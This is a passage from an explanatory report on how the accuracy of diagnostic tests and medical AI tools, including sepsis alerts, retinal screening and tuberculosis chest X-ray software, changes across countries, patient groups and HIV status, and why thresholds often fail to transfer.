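Some differences were much larger than those averages. In the meta-analysis of CT scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), prevalence ranged from 25% to 82%. From the lowest prevalence to the highest, the estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and the specificity fell from 97% to 58%. A positive scan therefore multiplied the odds of a clot by about 25 where clots were least common, but by only about 2.4 where they were most common.

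A much larger comparison in 2023 covered 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, the researchers divided the studies into four groups by prevalence. From the lowest-prevalence group to the highest, the odds that a test would detect the disease in a sick person rose by 47%, and the odds that it would correctly rule out the disease in a healthy person fell by 53%.

For the hypothetical tool in the first section, changes of that size would raise sensitivity from 90% to 93% and lower specificity from 70% to 52%. Where half of patients have the disease, a flagged patient would then have a 66% chance of having it, instead of 75%. The negative predictive value would stay at about 88%.

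A letter in reply, *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence in a Big Data study*, argues that the result does not contradict the textbooks, because the studies involved different tests for different conditions and a setting with little disease needs a test with very high specificity. But the researchers grouped studies by prevalence within each meta-analysis, so they mostly compared similar tests for the same condition, rather than tests for rare diseases with tests for common ones. This weakens the objection, although one meta-analysis can include studies that used different cut-offs.

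### Does referral explain the pattern?

Referral can produce this pattern without any change in how a disease looks. Suppose 100 of a family doctor's 1,000 patients have a disease, and a symptom occurs in 60% of those 100 and in 20% of the other 900. The doctor refers everyone with the symptom and one in five of the patients without it.

| | Before referral | After referral |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 68 |
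| Patients without the disease | 900 | 324 |
| Prevalence | 10% | 17% |
| Sensitivity of the symptom | 60% | 88% |
| Specificity of the symptom | 80% | 44% |
| Chance of disease with the symptom | 25% | 25% |

The chance of disease given the symptom doesn't change, because every patient who has the symptom goes to the hospital. A specialist who combined the hospital's prevalence with the family doctor's accuracy figures would count the symptom twice and get 39%. *Symptom checkers* (2026) raises this concern about software that advises people at home on whether to seek care. Patients at a clinic may be there because of the symptoms the software asks about, so its accuracy there may not apply at home.

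If referral usually worked this way, tests would have lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral than after it. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, looked for this pattern in 156 studies of 13 tests and found it in none of the tests. Before referral, seven tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, two were higher on both measures, and four were lower on both. Referral also did not always raise prevalence. Influenza and strep throat were more common among unreferred patients, probably because family doctors treat most cases themselves.

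These results show that referral has no uniform effect, but it could still affect accuracy in particular cases. The sample was small, and seven of the 13 tests were signs or symptoms that a clinician has to judge. Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest that family doctors who fear missing a cancer may count even faint signs as positive, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Software with a fixed threshold does not become more cautious, so findings about human judgement may not apply to it. The only imaging test, ultrasound for sinusitis, was 22 percentage points less sensitive before referral than after. Either milder disease or less experienced operators could explain this.

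Part of the link between prevalence and accuracy may come from errors in the reference standard. Suppose a perfect tool is tested against a laboratory method that misses one in five sick people and never gives a false positive. If half of 100 patients are sick, the laboratory clears the 50 healthy people and ten sick ones. The tool correctly flags those ten, but they count as false alarms, so its reported specificity is 83%. If only 1% were sick, the reported specificity would be 99.8%. Tuberculosis studies face this problem because sputum tests miss some cases. A tool's real specificity could therefore vary less with prevalence than published figures suggest.

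### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Researchers tested its first version on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Its predictions were less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, the model was less accurate at these hospitals because more of their patients without sepsis resembled patients who had it.

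Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

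Its accuracy still varied greatly between sites. To compare them, Wong and colleagues chose a threshold for each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last row of this table is calculated from their rounded figures by applying MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity to each site's own sepsis rate, as someone would if they assumed pure prior shift.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
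|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Actual PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV expected under prior shift | 39% | 51% | 35% | 22% |

Alerts were less reliable at Michigan than at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan. Under prior shift, the higher sepsis rate should have made them much more reliable. But an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by only about 3.5 at Michigan, compared with 15 at MetroHealth, and this difference more than cancelled out the higher rate. At all three other sites, using MetroHealth's PPV of 20% unchanged would have given a more accurate estimate than correcting it for prevalence.

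Each site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so this was not a clean test of moving one model between hospitals. The fine-tuning could also explain some of the differences in thresholds. The AUC did not follow the sepsis rate exactly, since Oregon had more sepsis than Michigan but a higher AUC.

Wong and colleagues think the kind of sepsis mattered, because cases that begin during a hospital stay are harder to predict than those patients arrive with. At Emory and MetroHealth, 72% and 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. The model is also partly prognostic, because it forecasts sepsis before patients meet the criteria for it. Van Amsterdam argues on causal grounds that a prognostic model's AUC will vary with the mix of patients.

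Two other studies from 2026 show that the performance of sepsis models can vary even within one organisation. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services of a single hospital. Rule-based scores were worse at separating patients with and without sepsis in services where their input measurements were less informative, while machine-learning models performed more consistently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that a locally trained model's discrimination and precision varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. Two hospitals could therefore report different accuracy for the same model if they define sepsis differently.

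### A retinal model from Singapore in Zambia

Results have been more encouraging for software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence using deep learning to screen for … diabetic retinopathy in Africa*, tested a model from Singapore on patients in Zambia. The model was trained on 76,370 photographs of 13,099 people with diabetes, according to Seminara's *Using AI to Screen for Diabetic Retinopathy in Africa*.

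The Zambian test used 4,504 photographs of 1,574 people. Nova Hub's *Population-based eye screening study published in The Lancet* gives an AUC of 0.973 for retinopathy serious enough to need referral, with a sensitivity of 92.25% and a specificity of 89.04%. The model caught 99.42% of sight-threatening cases.

More of the Zambian patients may have had advanced damage, which alone would have raised the model's sensitivity. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* (2025) cites research in which people in sub-Saharan Africa progressed from healthy retinas to sight-threatening disease at five times the European rate. The review still considers it a valid concern that a model developed in one population may not work in another with a different ethnic make-up.

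Results elsewhere are mixed. Chia (2023) reports that a deep-learning system had higher sensitivity than a retinal specialist among Indigenous Australians, and similar specificity. In Dominica, an AI system caught only 77.5% of the cases that a human grader identified among 587 people, counting those whose photographs were too poor to grade. Correcting for prevalence would not fix poor photographs.

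Retinopathy may also be an unusually favourable case. Specialists grade it from the same photograph the model uses, so the same damage should get the same grade in Zambia as in Singapore. An X-ray alone cannot confirm tuberculosis, because two people can have similar shadows on their lungs and a sputum test may find the disease in only one of them.

### When prior shift is a useful approximation

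The argument for assuming prior shift is that ignoring prevalence can cause a much larger error. When prevalence rises from 0.5% to 50%, the odds of disease rise 199-fold, and the hypothetical tool's PPV rises from 1.5% to 75%. If accuracy also changed by the average amount found in the 2023 comparison, the PPV would be 66%. A clinic that corrected only for prevalence would then overestimate the PPV by 9 percentage points, while one that kept the old figure would underestimate it by more than 60. Van Amsterdam also found steadier AUCs for diagnostic models in another team's review, which offers some further support, though the review included few such models.

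Butler and colleagues, however, write that shifts affecting several things at once are "more common than not in healthcare". They do not count cases, but both large comparisons support the view that patients and prevalence often change together. The average effect is also a poor guide to any particular test, because the changes in the 2013 comparison ranged from nothing to 40 percentage points. Some tests became more accurate after referral and others less accurate, so even the direction of the error is hard to predict.

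How much a change in accuracy matters therefore depends largely on how much prevalence differs. Prevalence can differ so much between a screening van and a specialist ward that a moderate change in accuracy hardly matters. When it differs by a factor of two or three between hospitals, as in the sepsis study, other differences between their patients can matter more, and correcting for prevalence alone can make an estimate worse. Knowing the local prevalence does not solve the separate problem of a disease missing from the model's list.

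## What happened when tuberculosis X-ray software moved between countries?

TB X-ray software offers a better test of these ideas than most medical AI, because independent researchers have run the same products on X-rays from many countries. *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB* describes a trial of mobile screening around Kampala, Uganda, in which a product called qXR scored each chest X-ray from 0 to 1, usually within two minutes. During part of the trial, staff offered people who scored above 0.1 Xpert Ultra, a more sensitive version of the Xpert TB test.

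Tuberculosis X-ray software does not always move from rich countries to poor ones. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 products on X-rays from South Africa. Six came from companies in China, India and South Korea, four from Europe and two from South Africa. Some developers train their products on X-rays from places where tuberculosis is fairly common. JF Healthcare used 124,394 X-rays from China, according to *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (2020), an evaluation of five products in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Such a product can still fail in another country with a lot of tuberculosis if patients there have milder disease or more scars from old disease.

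### Twelve products in South Africa

The South African X-rays came from a national survey that screened 35,191 people aged 15 and over between 2017 and 2019. Survey staff asked for sputum from anyone who reported a cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss, and from anyone whose X-ray looked abnormal to a survey doctor. Laboratories tested the sputum with Xpert Ultra and by culture, which means trying to grow the bacteria from it. A positive result on either test counted as tuberculosis, but a trace result on Xpert Ultra counted only if the culture was positive.

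Qin and colleagues included all 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and usable records, plus a random sample of 516 people without it. The researchers ran the software themselves. The developers saw only four trial images, which the researchers excluded from the sample.

| Product and maker's country | AUC | Threshold closest to 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
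| Lunit (South Korea) | 0.902 | 0.07 | 67.7% |
| Nexus (South Africa) | 0.897 | 0.48 | 67.1% |
| qXR (India) | 0.878 | 0.18 | 62.3% |
| JF CXR-2 (China) | 0.865 | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| Xvision (Romania) | 0.861 | 0.11 | 58.6% |
| ChestEye (Lithuania) | 0.84–0.86 | 0.08 | 61.3% |
| InferRead (China) | 0.84–0.86 | 0.26 | 54.9% |
| CAD4TB (Netherlands) | 0.84–0.86 | 3 out of 100 | 55.7% |
| Genki (India) | 0.84–0.86 | 0.02 | 54.5% |
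| TiSepX-TB (South Korea) | below 0.80 | 0.18 | 48.0% |
| XrayAME (Belgium) | below 0.80 | 0.02 | 36.9% |
| RADIFY (South Africa) | below 0.80 | 0.02 | 32.5% |

WHO's target for a test that decides who needs a confirmatory test is at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Lunit and Nexus came within the margin of error of that target. RADIFY did not come close to 90% sensitivity at any useful threshold, so the table gives its result at 82.6% sensitivity. The maker's nationality did not predict performance, since one South African product came second and the other came last.

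Among the 11 products that score X-rays from 0 to 1, the threshold needed to detect roughly 90% of people with tuberculosis ranged from 0.02 to 0.48. A score of 0.3 from one product therefore can't be compared directly with a 0.3 from another. Some manufacturers recommend a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, Nexus detected 89% of the people with tuberculosis and Lunit 80%, but ChestEye and XrayAME each detected fewer than half.

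### Thresholds from Dhaka and Ho Chi Minh City

A programme that buys one of these products could take its threshold from a published study. Qin and colleagues checked what would have happened if South Africa had done so. CAD4TB had reached 90% sensitivity in Dhaka at a threshold of 50, but the same version at the same threshold detected only 64% of people with tuberculosis in the South African sample.

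The Dhaka evaluation also gave thresholds for four other products, all higher than those needed in South Africa. In the next table, only the 64% is a published result. The ranges are estimates based on the spread of scores among the South African patients and the sensitivities that Qin and colleagues report at nearby thresholds. They are also less certain because the two studies may have used different versions of these four products.

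| Product | Threshold for 90% sensitivity in Dhaka | Threshold for 90% sensitivity in South Africa | Sensitivity in South Africa at the Dhaka threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | 50 | 3 | 64% |
| JF | 0.92 | 0.23 | 50–75% |
| Lunit | 0.60 | 0.07 | 75–80% |
| qXR | 0.60 | 0.18 | 75–81% |
| InferRead | 0.34 | 0.26 | 86–90% |

The size of the gap between two thresholds is a poor guide to the harm, which depends on how many people with tuberculosis score within the gap. Lunit's threshold fell from 0.60 to 0.07, but few people with tuberculosis score between those values because the software gives most of them a score near the top of the scale. CAD4TB's scores for South African patients were spread much more evenly, with a quarter below 27.

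A second set of thresholds came from Viet Nam. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021), in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, used 1,032 X-rays from mobile screening in Ho Chi Minh City. They set each product's threshold to match an expert reader who had caught 95.5% of the cases. The thresholds were 44.1 out of 100 for qXR, 46.7 for CAD4TB and 53.8 for InferRead. Qin and colleagues, who had the same versions of all three, calculated that at these thresholds qXR would have caught 83% of the South African cases, CAD4TB 66% and InferRead 76%.

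In the population that Qin and colleagues used for their modelling, 9,000 people of whom 2% have tuberculosis, CAD4TB at the Dhaka threshold would miss 65 of the 180 cases. Lowering the threshold to 3 would cut the missed cases to 18, but the programme would then have to test about 3,900 people without tuberculosis. A programme that had budgeted for the Dhaka threshold would probably not have enough tests.

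That official could not have seen the problem from the AUCs. CAD4TB's AUC was 0.82 in Ho Chi Minh City and a little higher in South Africa, so it ranked the South African patients at least as well. The scores of people with tuberculosis had moved down the scale, but this does not show up in the AUC if the scores of people without the disease move down too.

Years earlier, in *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, Qin, Sander and colleagues had already evaluated three systems at several sites and found that a single cut-off performed differently at each one. The best cut-off can also change with a new version of the software. In a Chinese study from February 2026, *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening*, it was 0.085, compared with 0.350 when researchers tested an earlier version.

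### Why prevalence cannot explain the missed cases

If only prevalence had differed (pure prior shift), a threshold of 50 would have caught about 90% of tuberculosis cases in South Africa, as it did in Dhaka. Sensitivity was 26 percentage points lower, too large a drop to be chance, since sampling error with 258 cases could plausibly account for only about six points. So either the X-rays of South African patients with tuberculosis looked different, because their disease or the equipment differed, or the two studies differed in whom they counted as having tuberculosis.

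| | Dhaka | Ho Chi Minh City | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 23,954 | 1,032 | 774 |
| Share with tuberculosis | 15.3% | 12.9% | 33.3%, by design |
| Symptoms | 98% of all participants | 78% of those with tuberculosis | 43% of those with tuberculosis |
| Test that defined tuberculosis | Xpert | Xpert | Xpert Ultra or culture |

The most obvious possible explanation for the lower scores in South Africa is that the disease was less severe there. Nearly everyone in the Dhaka group had symptoms, whereas 57% of the South Africans with tuberculosis had none and were found only because a survey doctor thought their X-ray looked abnormal. People without symptoms are likely to have less lung damage, and therefore lower scores.

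One of Qin and colleagues' results seems to count against this. Within the South African sample, sensitivity did not differ significantly between people with and without symptoms. But the survey collected sputum from people without symptoms only if their X-rays looked abnormal, while people with symptoms qualified for sputum testing whatever their X-rays showed. The symptom-free patients in the sample therefore all had abnormal X-rays, which could easily hide a difference in sensitivity.

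The definition of tuberculosis probably matters as well. Culture can detect smaller numbers of bacteria than Xpert. Of the 258 South African cases, 61 counted only because of a positive culture. Xpert Ultra was negative in 38 of these, found only a trace in 21, and was not done in two. A study that relied on Xpert alone would have left most of these people out of the tuberculosis group, and if their X-rays showed fainter signs of disease than average, the software's sensitivity would have looked better. Measured sensitivity could therefore differ between two countries because of the tests used, even if their patients were identical.

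The effect of equipment is harder to judge. Codlin and colleagues tested the software on X-rays from two makes of machine. ChestEye's AUC was 0.77 on the first and 0.65 on the second, and Genki's was 0.81 and 0.72. But about 6% of the people X-rayed on the first make had tuberculosis, compared with 19% on the second, so differences between the patients may account for some of the drop. Nobody has X-rayed the same South Africans on the Dhaka machines, and the published figures cannot separate the effects of severity, equipment and laboratory test.

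A survey in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, had the same problem. Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues (2021) report in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* that the team began with a CAD4TB threshold of 60, because earlier studies suggested that it would catch more than 80% of active tuberculosis. During the pilot phase, the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist later judged abnormal at that threshold. The team had sent home 131 people who should have given sputum. Staff had to visit them, and obtained samples from 109 but could not reach the other 22.

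The 27% in the pilot and the expected 80% measure different things, because an abnormal X-ray does not always mean tuberculosis. The full survey allows a closer comparison. Of the 99 people it found with tuberculosis, a quarter scored below 44 and half below 63, so a threshold of 60 would have missed between a quarter and a half of them. The team had already lowered the threshold to 25. Most earlier evaluations of CAD4TB had involved patients who went to a clinic because they felt ill, whereas 79% of the people with tuberculosis in this survey had no symptoms.

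### What the South African sample leaves out

Qin and colleagues chose how many people with and without tuberculosis to include, so the positive predictive value (PPV) in their sample does not apply to a clinic. With CAD4TB's threshold at 3, the PPV was about 50% in the sample and about 4% in the modelled population.

The survey also took no sputum from people who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray, and the sample includes none of them. Some will have had tuberculosis that the survey doctors could not see, and the software would probably have given many of those cases low scores too. The real sensitivities are therefore probably lower than the published ones, including the 64%.

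Leaving out people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray seems more likely to have lowered the published specificities than to have raised them. Most of these people do not have tuberculosis, and the software should clear most of them, so including them would raise specificity. Codlin and colleagues expect the same effect in their own sample, which also consists largely of people with abnormal X-rays. Qin and colleagues, however, think the omission probably made the published specificities too high.

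The ranking of the products is less certain than the failure of the thresholds. The researchers calculated that they needed 291 people with tuberculosis to compare 12 products properly, but they had 258. Small differences in AUC between products next to each other in the table may be due to chance.

### False alarms after past tuberculosis

Tuberculosis often leaves scars on the lungs even after successful treatment, and these can look like active disease on an X-ray. In Qin and colleagues' South African sample, qXR with a threshold of 0.5 correctly classified as negative 87% of people who had never had tuberculosis, but only 37% of those who had had it before and did not have it now.

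qXR was somewhat more sensitive in people who had had tuberculosis before (87% compared with 77%), but this does not make up for the false alarms. A flag multiplied the odds of active tuberculosis by about 6 in people with no history of the disease but by only 1.4 in people with a history of it, so it is weak evidence of active disease in someone with old scars.

This can reverse what a doctor would expect from prevalence. In the KwaZulu-Natal survey, 2.1% of people who had had tuberculosis before had it again, compared with 0.8% of everyone else. If qXR's figures held there, a flagged person with past tuberculosis would have about a 3% chance of active disease, compared with about 5% for a flagged person who had never had tuberculosis.

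Using a separate threshold for former tuberculosis patients still leaves many false positives among them. To catch 90% of cases, qXR needed a threshold of 0.34 in people with past tuberculosis and 0.14 in people without. At those thresholds, its specificity was 33% in people with past tuberculosis and 66% in people without. The scores of scarred lungs and infected lungs overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

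qXR is not unusual. Codlin and colleagues examined the seven best products in Ho Chi Minh City, where a third of the participants had had tuberculosis before. Six products had a significantly lower AUC in those participants. JF Healthcare's fell from 0.82 to 0.66 and CAD4TB's from 0.85 to 0.76. The reference standard may partly explain the lower AUCs, because Xpert can stay positive for many months after successful treatment. Some of the former patients counted as missed cases may have been cured.

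These scars link specificity to prevalence. A country where tuberculosis has been common for decades has many survivors, who raise the share of people without the disease whose X-rays look suspicious. Software brought there from a place with little tuberculosis will be used on more people who have the disease and more people whose old scars resemble it. Qin and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more people survive tuberculosis and live longer.

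Some people with high scores but no laboratory confirmation have had tuberculosis before or develop it later. Ruperez, Busang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey*, studied four communities in Zambia and South Africa, where 333 people who gave sputum had CAD4TB scores of 70 or more. Laboratory tests did not confirm tuberculosis in 254 of them. The researchers followed up 162 of this group after a median of nine months. Of those 162, 65% reported past tuberculosis, and ten (6%) had developed the disease since the survey.

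That is about 7% a year, compared with a national rate of about 0.3% in Zambia. Some of the ten may already have been ill at the time of the survey, since only 58% of the 254 had a culture to confirm a negative Xpert result. An accuracy study would count all ten as false positives. A high score with a negative sputum test may be a reason for a clinic to see the patient again in a few months.

### Comparisons across several countries

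In the largest recent comparison, *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) tested seven products on 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Viet Nam. All the participants had gone to an outpatient clinic with a cough that had lasted at least two weeks. At 90% sensitivity, the products' specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%, and three products reached WHO's target.

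CAD4TB performed best, but it had ranked seventh of 12 on the same measure in Qin and colleagues' sample. A health ministry could easily have chosen different software depending on which study's ranking it used.

Accuracy in the seven-country study varied by country and by type of patient. Setting a threshold for each group reduced the variation, except among people aged 50 and over, people with past tuberculosis and people with HIV, presumably because the X-rays of sick and healthy people look more alike in these groups. Their results need to be handled separately.

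How people come to be tested may affect the software's accuracy more than the country they live in. The review *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* cites a study of 1,392 adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa, in which version 7 of CAD4TB had a specificity of 68% at 90% sensitivity. Qin and colleagues also used version 7 in South Africa, but on people from a survey, and found a specificity of 56%.

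### Screening migrants and homeless people

Countries with little tuberculosis mostly use chest X-rays to screen groups at higher risk, such as migrants, prisoners and homeless people. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) tested three products on X-rays of people in 18 countries who were about to move to the United States. Of the 1,769 people with laboratory results, only 1.5% had symptoms. Measured against those results, which came mostly from cultures, Lunit had an AUC of 0.85, qXR 0.75 and CAD4TB 0.71.

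The older versions of qXR and CAD4TB in this study had done far better elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* reports that among 2,370 adults with symptoms in Karachi, Pakistan, the same two versions had specificities of 75% and 69% at a sensitivity of 93%. Among the migrants, both had lower specificity than Lunit, which reached only 54.5% at a sensitivity of 90%.

Much of this gap comes from how the migrants were selected. Clinics took sputum mainly from people whose X-rays or examinations had already suggested tuberculosis, so 91% of those without the disease had abnormal X-rays. Expert radiologists who read the same images had a specificity of only 13.7%. Among all migrants, most of whom presumably have clear lungs, the software would wrongly flag a smaller share of people without tuberculosis.

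The choice of reference standard changed the results even more. Gelaw and colleagues found that CAD4TB had an AUC of 0.71 when judged against laboratory culture and 0.87 when judged against a radiologist's opinion, although the two analyses did not cover quite the same people. A programme that validated the software against its own radiologists could therefore overestimate how accurately it detects tuberculosis.

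The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which oversees these examinations, has tried building its own software. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024) trained models on X-rays from the immigration examinations to help check the quality of readings at overseas clinics. Training on these X-rays avoids much of the mismatch between training patients and tested patients, but few health services have a comparable archive.

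The clearest evidence on how the software performs at very low prevalence comes from London. In *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs*, Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues (2018) ran an older version of CAD4TB on the X-rays of 38,961 people whom a mobile unit had screened in places such as homeless hostels, drug treatment services and prisons. Only 87 of them, or 0.2%, had active tuberculosis. At a threshold of 39.8, the software flagged 83 of the 87, along with 17,218 people who did not have active tuberculosis, giving a PPV of 0.5%.

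Such a flag would be nearly worthless as a diagnosis, but Melendez and colleagues wanted to use the software to spare human readers the X-rays that were almost certainly normal. It cleared 21,660 people, only four of whom had tuberculosis, which would have left a reader with less than half of the images to look at. The NPV of 99.98% is less impressive than it sounds, because 99.8% of the whole group did not have tuberculosis. It is more useful to compare the rate of tuberculosis among cleared people, about one in 5,400, with the rate in the whole group, about one in 450.

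The London threshold would also have missed more people with tuberculosis in KwaZulu-Natal. The survey there used the same version of CAD4TB, and a threshold of 40 caught 80% of people with tuberculosis, compared with 95% in London. London's figure may overstate the software's sensitivity. A radiographer had read the X-rays, and the programme's diagnoses depended partly on what the X-rays showed, so it could have missed people with tuberculosis whose X-rays looked normal. The KwaZulu-Natal team also took sputum from people with symptoms or fairly low scores, and a radiologist judged the X-rays of 19 of the 99 people with tuberculosis to be normal.

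### Trials that count patients

All of these studies measure how well scores match a diagnosis, not whether the software helps more people get treated or survive. Nguyen and colleagues describe the evidence on cure, survival and quality of life as limited, though they find signs that the software can make screening more efficient. Estimates of the cost per case found vary widely between India, Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia, so the economic results may be no easier to transfer between countries than the thresholds.

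The Ugandan trial, CHASE-TB, counts how many people start tuberculosis treatment in eight areas within 200 kilometres of Kampala. Each area alternates, in random order, between two ways of screening for four months at a time, with four-month breaks in between. The X-ray unit either goes to public places where local clinic staff think undiagnosed tuberculosis is most common or stays beside the main health facility. The trial's researchers published a cost analysis, *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis*, in September 2026, while the trial was still under way. They have also used its data to study cut-offs, in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*.

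Both strategies use qXR, so the trial can show where to park the X-ray unit, but not whether the software leads to more treatment than a human reader would.

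## What does HIV do to these tools?

HIV raises the prevalence of tuberculosis among the people a clinic tests, and it can change how the disease looks on an X-ray. The virus destroys CD4 cells, which help direct the immune response. Doctors judge the damage by counting these cells in a cubic millimetre of blood. In adults, advanced HIV disease means a count below 200 or a serious illness that WHO classes as stage 3 or 4. Antiretroviral drugs usually allow the count to recover, so two people with HIV may have very different immune systems.

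### More tuberculosis, fewer signs of it

HIV's effect on tuberculosis prevalence depends on how weak the immune system is. In the KwaZulu-Natal survey, where about four-fifths of people with HIV were on treatment, Fehr and colleagues found tuberculosis in 1.4% of people with HIV and 0.8% of people without it. In the previous section's study of adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa (Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*), the results imply a prevalence of 9% in people without HIV, 9% in people with HIV whose CD4 count was above 200, and 22% in those with lower counts. *Design and protocol for a cluster randomised trial of enhanced diagnostics* reports that at Zomba Central Hospital in Malawi, 17% of inpatients with HIV in one arm of an earlier trial had confirmed tuberculosis.

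Bayes' rule could account for HIV if it changed only the prevalence of tuberculosis, but HIV also changes how the disease looks on a chest X-ray. Much of the lung damage in tuberculosis comes from the immune system's attack on infected tissue, which can hollow out cavities that show clearly on an X-ray. Advanced HIV disease weakens the immune system, so there may be fewer cavities. *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV* (Cuéllar-Nevárez, Linares Morales and colleagues, 2026) lists the patterns that can replace them: diffuse shadows, shadows low in the lungs, swollen lymph nodes, fluid around the lung, or an X-ray that looks normal. The disease may also spread to the brain, the lymph nodes or the blood, where a chest X-ray cannot show it.

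People with HIV who do not have tuberculosis may have other lung infections that resemble it. HIV can therefore lower specificity as well as sensitivity. Correcting for prevalence does not help a tool detect tuberculosis when the shadow is missing, or recognize when a shadow has another cause.

### Half the cases missed in Maputo

Jose Ruano Camps and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, compared qXR scores with clinicians' diagnoses at an outpatient clinic for advanced HIV disease in Maputo, Mozambique. The clinic admitted 487 new patients between October 2023 and September 2024, and qXR scored X-rays from 238 of them. The clinicians had made their diagnoses without using the scores. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5, the maker's default, which Mozambique's tuberculosis programme had adopted until it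 could set a local one.

| Software's reading | Patients | Average score | Diagnosed with tuberculosis | Confirmed by a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 143 | 0.07 | 43 (30%) | 8 |
| Abnormal, score below 0.5 | 27 | 0.34 | 15 (56%) | 3 |
| Score of 0.5 or above | 68 | 0.83 | 58 (85%) | 13 |
| No software reading | 249 | – | 34 (14%) | 9 |

Of the 238 patients with a score, 116 (49%) were diagnosed with tuberculosis. The software flagged 58 of them (50% sensitivity) and did not flag 112 of the 122 others (92% specificity). The PPV was 85%. The NPV was 66%, so about one in three unflagged patients had a tuberculosis diagnosis.

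Prevalence alone would not have produced so many missed cases. At the same threshold, an earlier version of qXR caught 81% of the cases in Qin and colleagues' South African sample. If qXR had been that sensitive in Maputo, 17% of the patients it did not flag would have had tuberculosis, half the share the clinic found.

Ruano Camps and colleagues recommend testing a lower threshold for patients like these but, judging by their figures, it would probably solve only part of the problem. If the clinic had flagged every X-ray that the software read as abnormal, sensitivity would have risen to 63% and specificity fallen to 82%. The 43 patients with "normal" readings would still have gone unflagged.

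### How far to trust the Maputo figures

The diagnoses are uncertain. Laboratories confirmed only 24 of the 116, and clinicians made the rest from symptoms, other findings and their own reading of the X-ray. X-rays that the software flagged probably looked suspicious to the clinicians too, which would make the software seem more accurate than it was. The PPV depends heavily on these judgements, since only 13 of the 68 flagged patients (19%) had laboratory confirmation. Sputum tests miss many cases in people with advanced HIV disease, so the true PPV is probably between 19% and 85%.

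The software flagged 13 of the 24 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis (54%), which makes it harder to attribute its low sensitivity to doubtful diagnoses. But this group is very small, and the clinic did not test everyone in the same way. Some of the unflagged patients may have had tuberculosis only outside the lungs, though the clinic's records do not show how many.

Selection is another weakness. The clinic meant to X-ray everyone at the first visit, but power cuts, software failures and the absence of a technician sometimes prevented this. Staff may have tried harder to arrange a later X-ray for patients they suspected had tuberculosis. Clinicians diagnosed tuberculosis in 49% of patients with a software reading and 14% of those without one. They diagnosed it in 31% of all 487 patients, and at that prevalence the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 73%.

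In a clinic where 5% of patients have tuberculosis, the PPV would be only about 25%, because among 10,000 people the software would flag 250 of the 500 with the disease and 760 of the 9,500 without it. The 85% at the Maputo clinic therefore reflects its patients as much as the software. The NPV would rise to 97% in the 5% clinic, which might reassure its managers even though the software would still miss half the cases.

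### More false alarms in Lesotho and South Africa

Bosman and colleagues found a nearly opposite pattern. They tested version 7 of CAD4TB and counted people as having tuberculosis if their sputum was positive on culture or Xpert Ultra. The next table includes case counts and predictive values calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

| | No HIV | HIV, CD4 above 200 | HIV, CD4 of 200 or below |
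|---|---|---|---|
| People | 610 | 410 | 188 |
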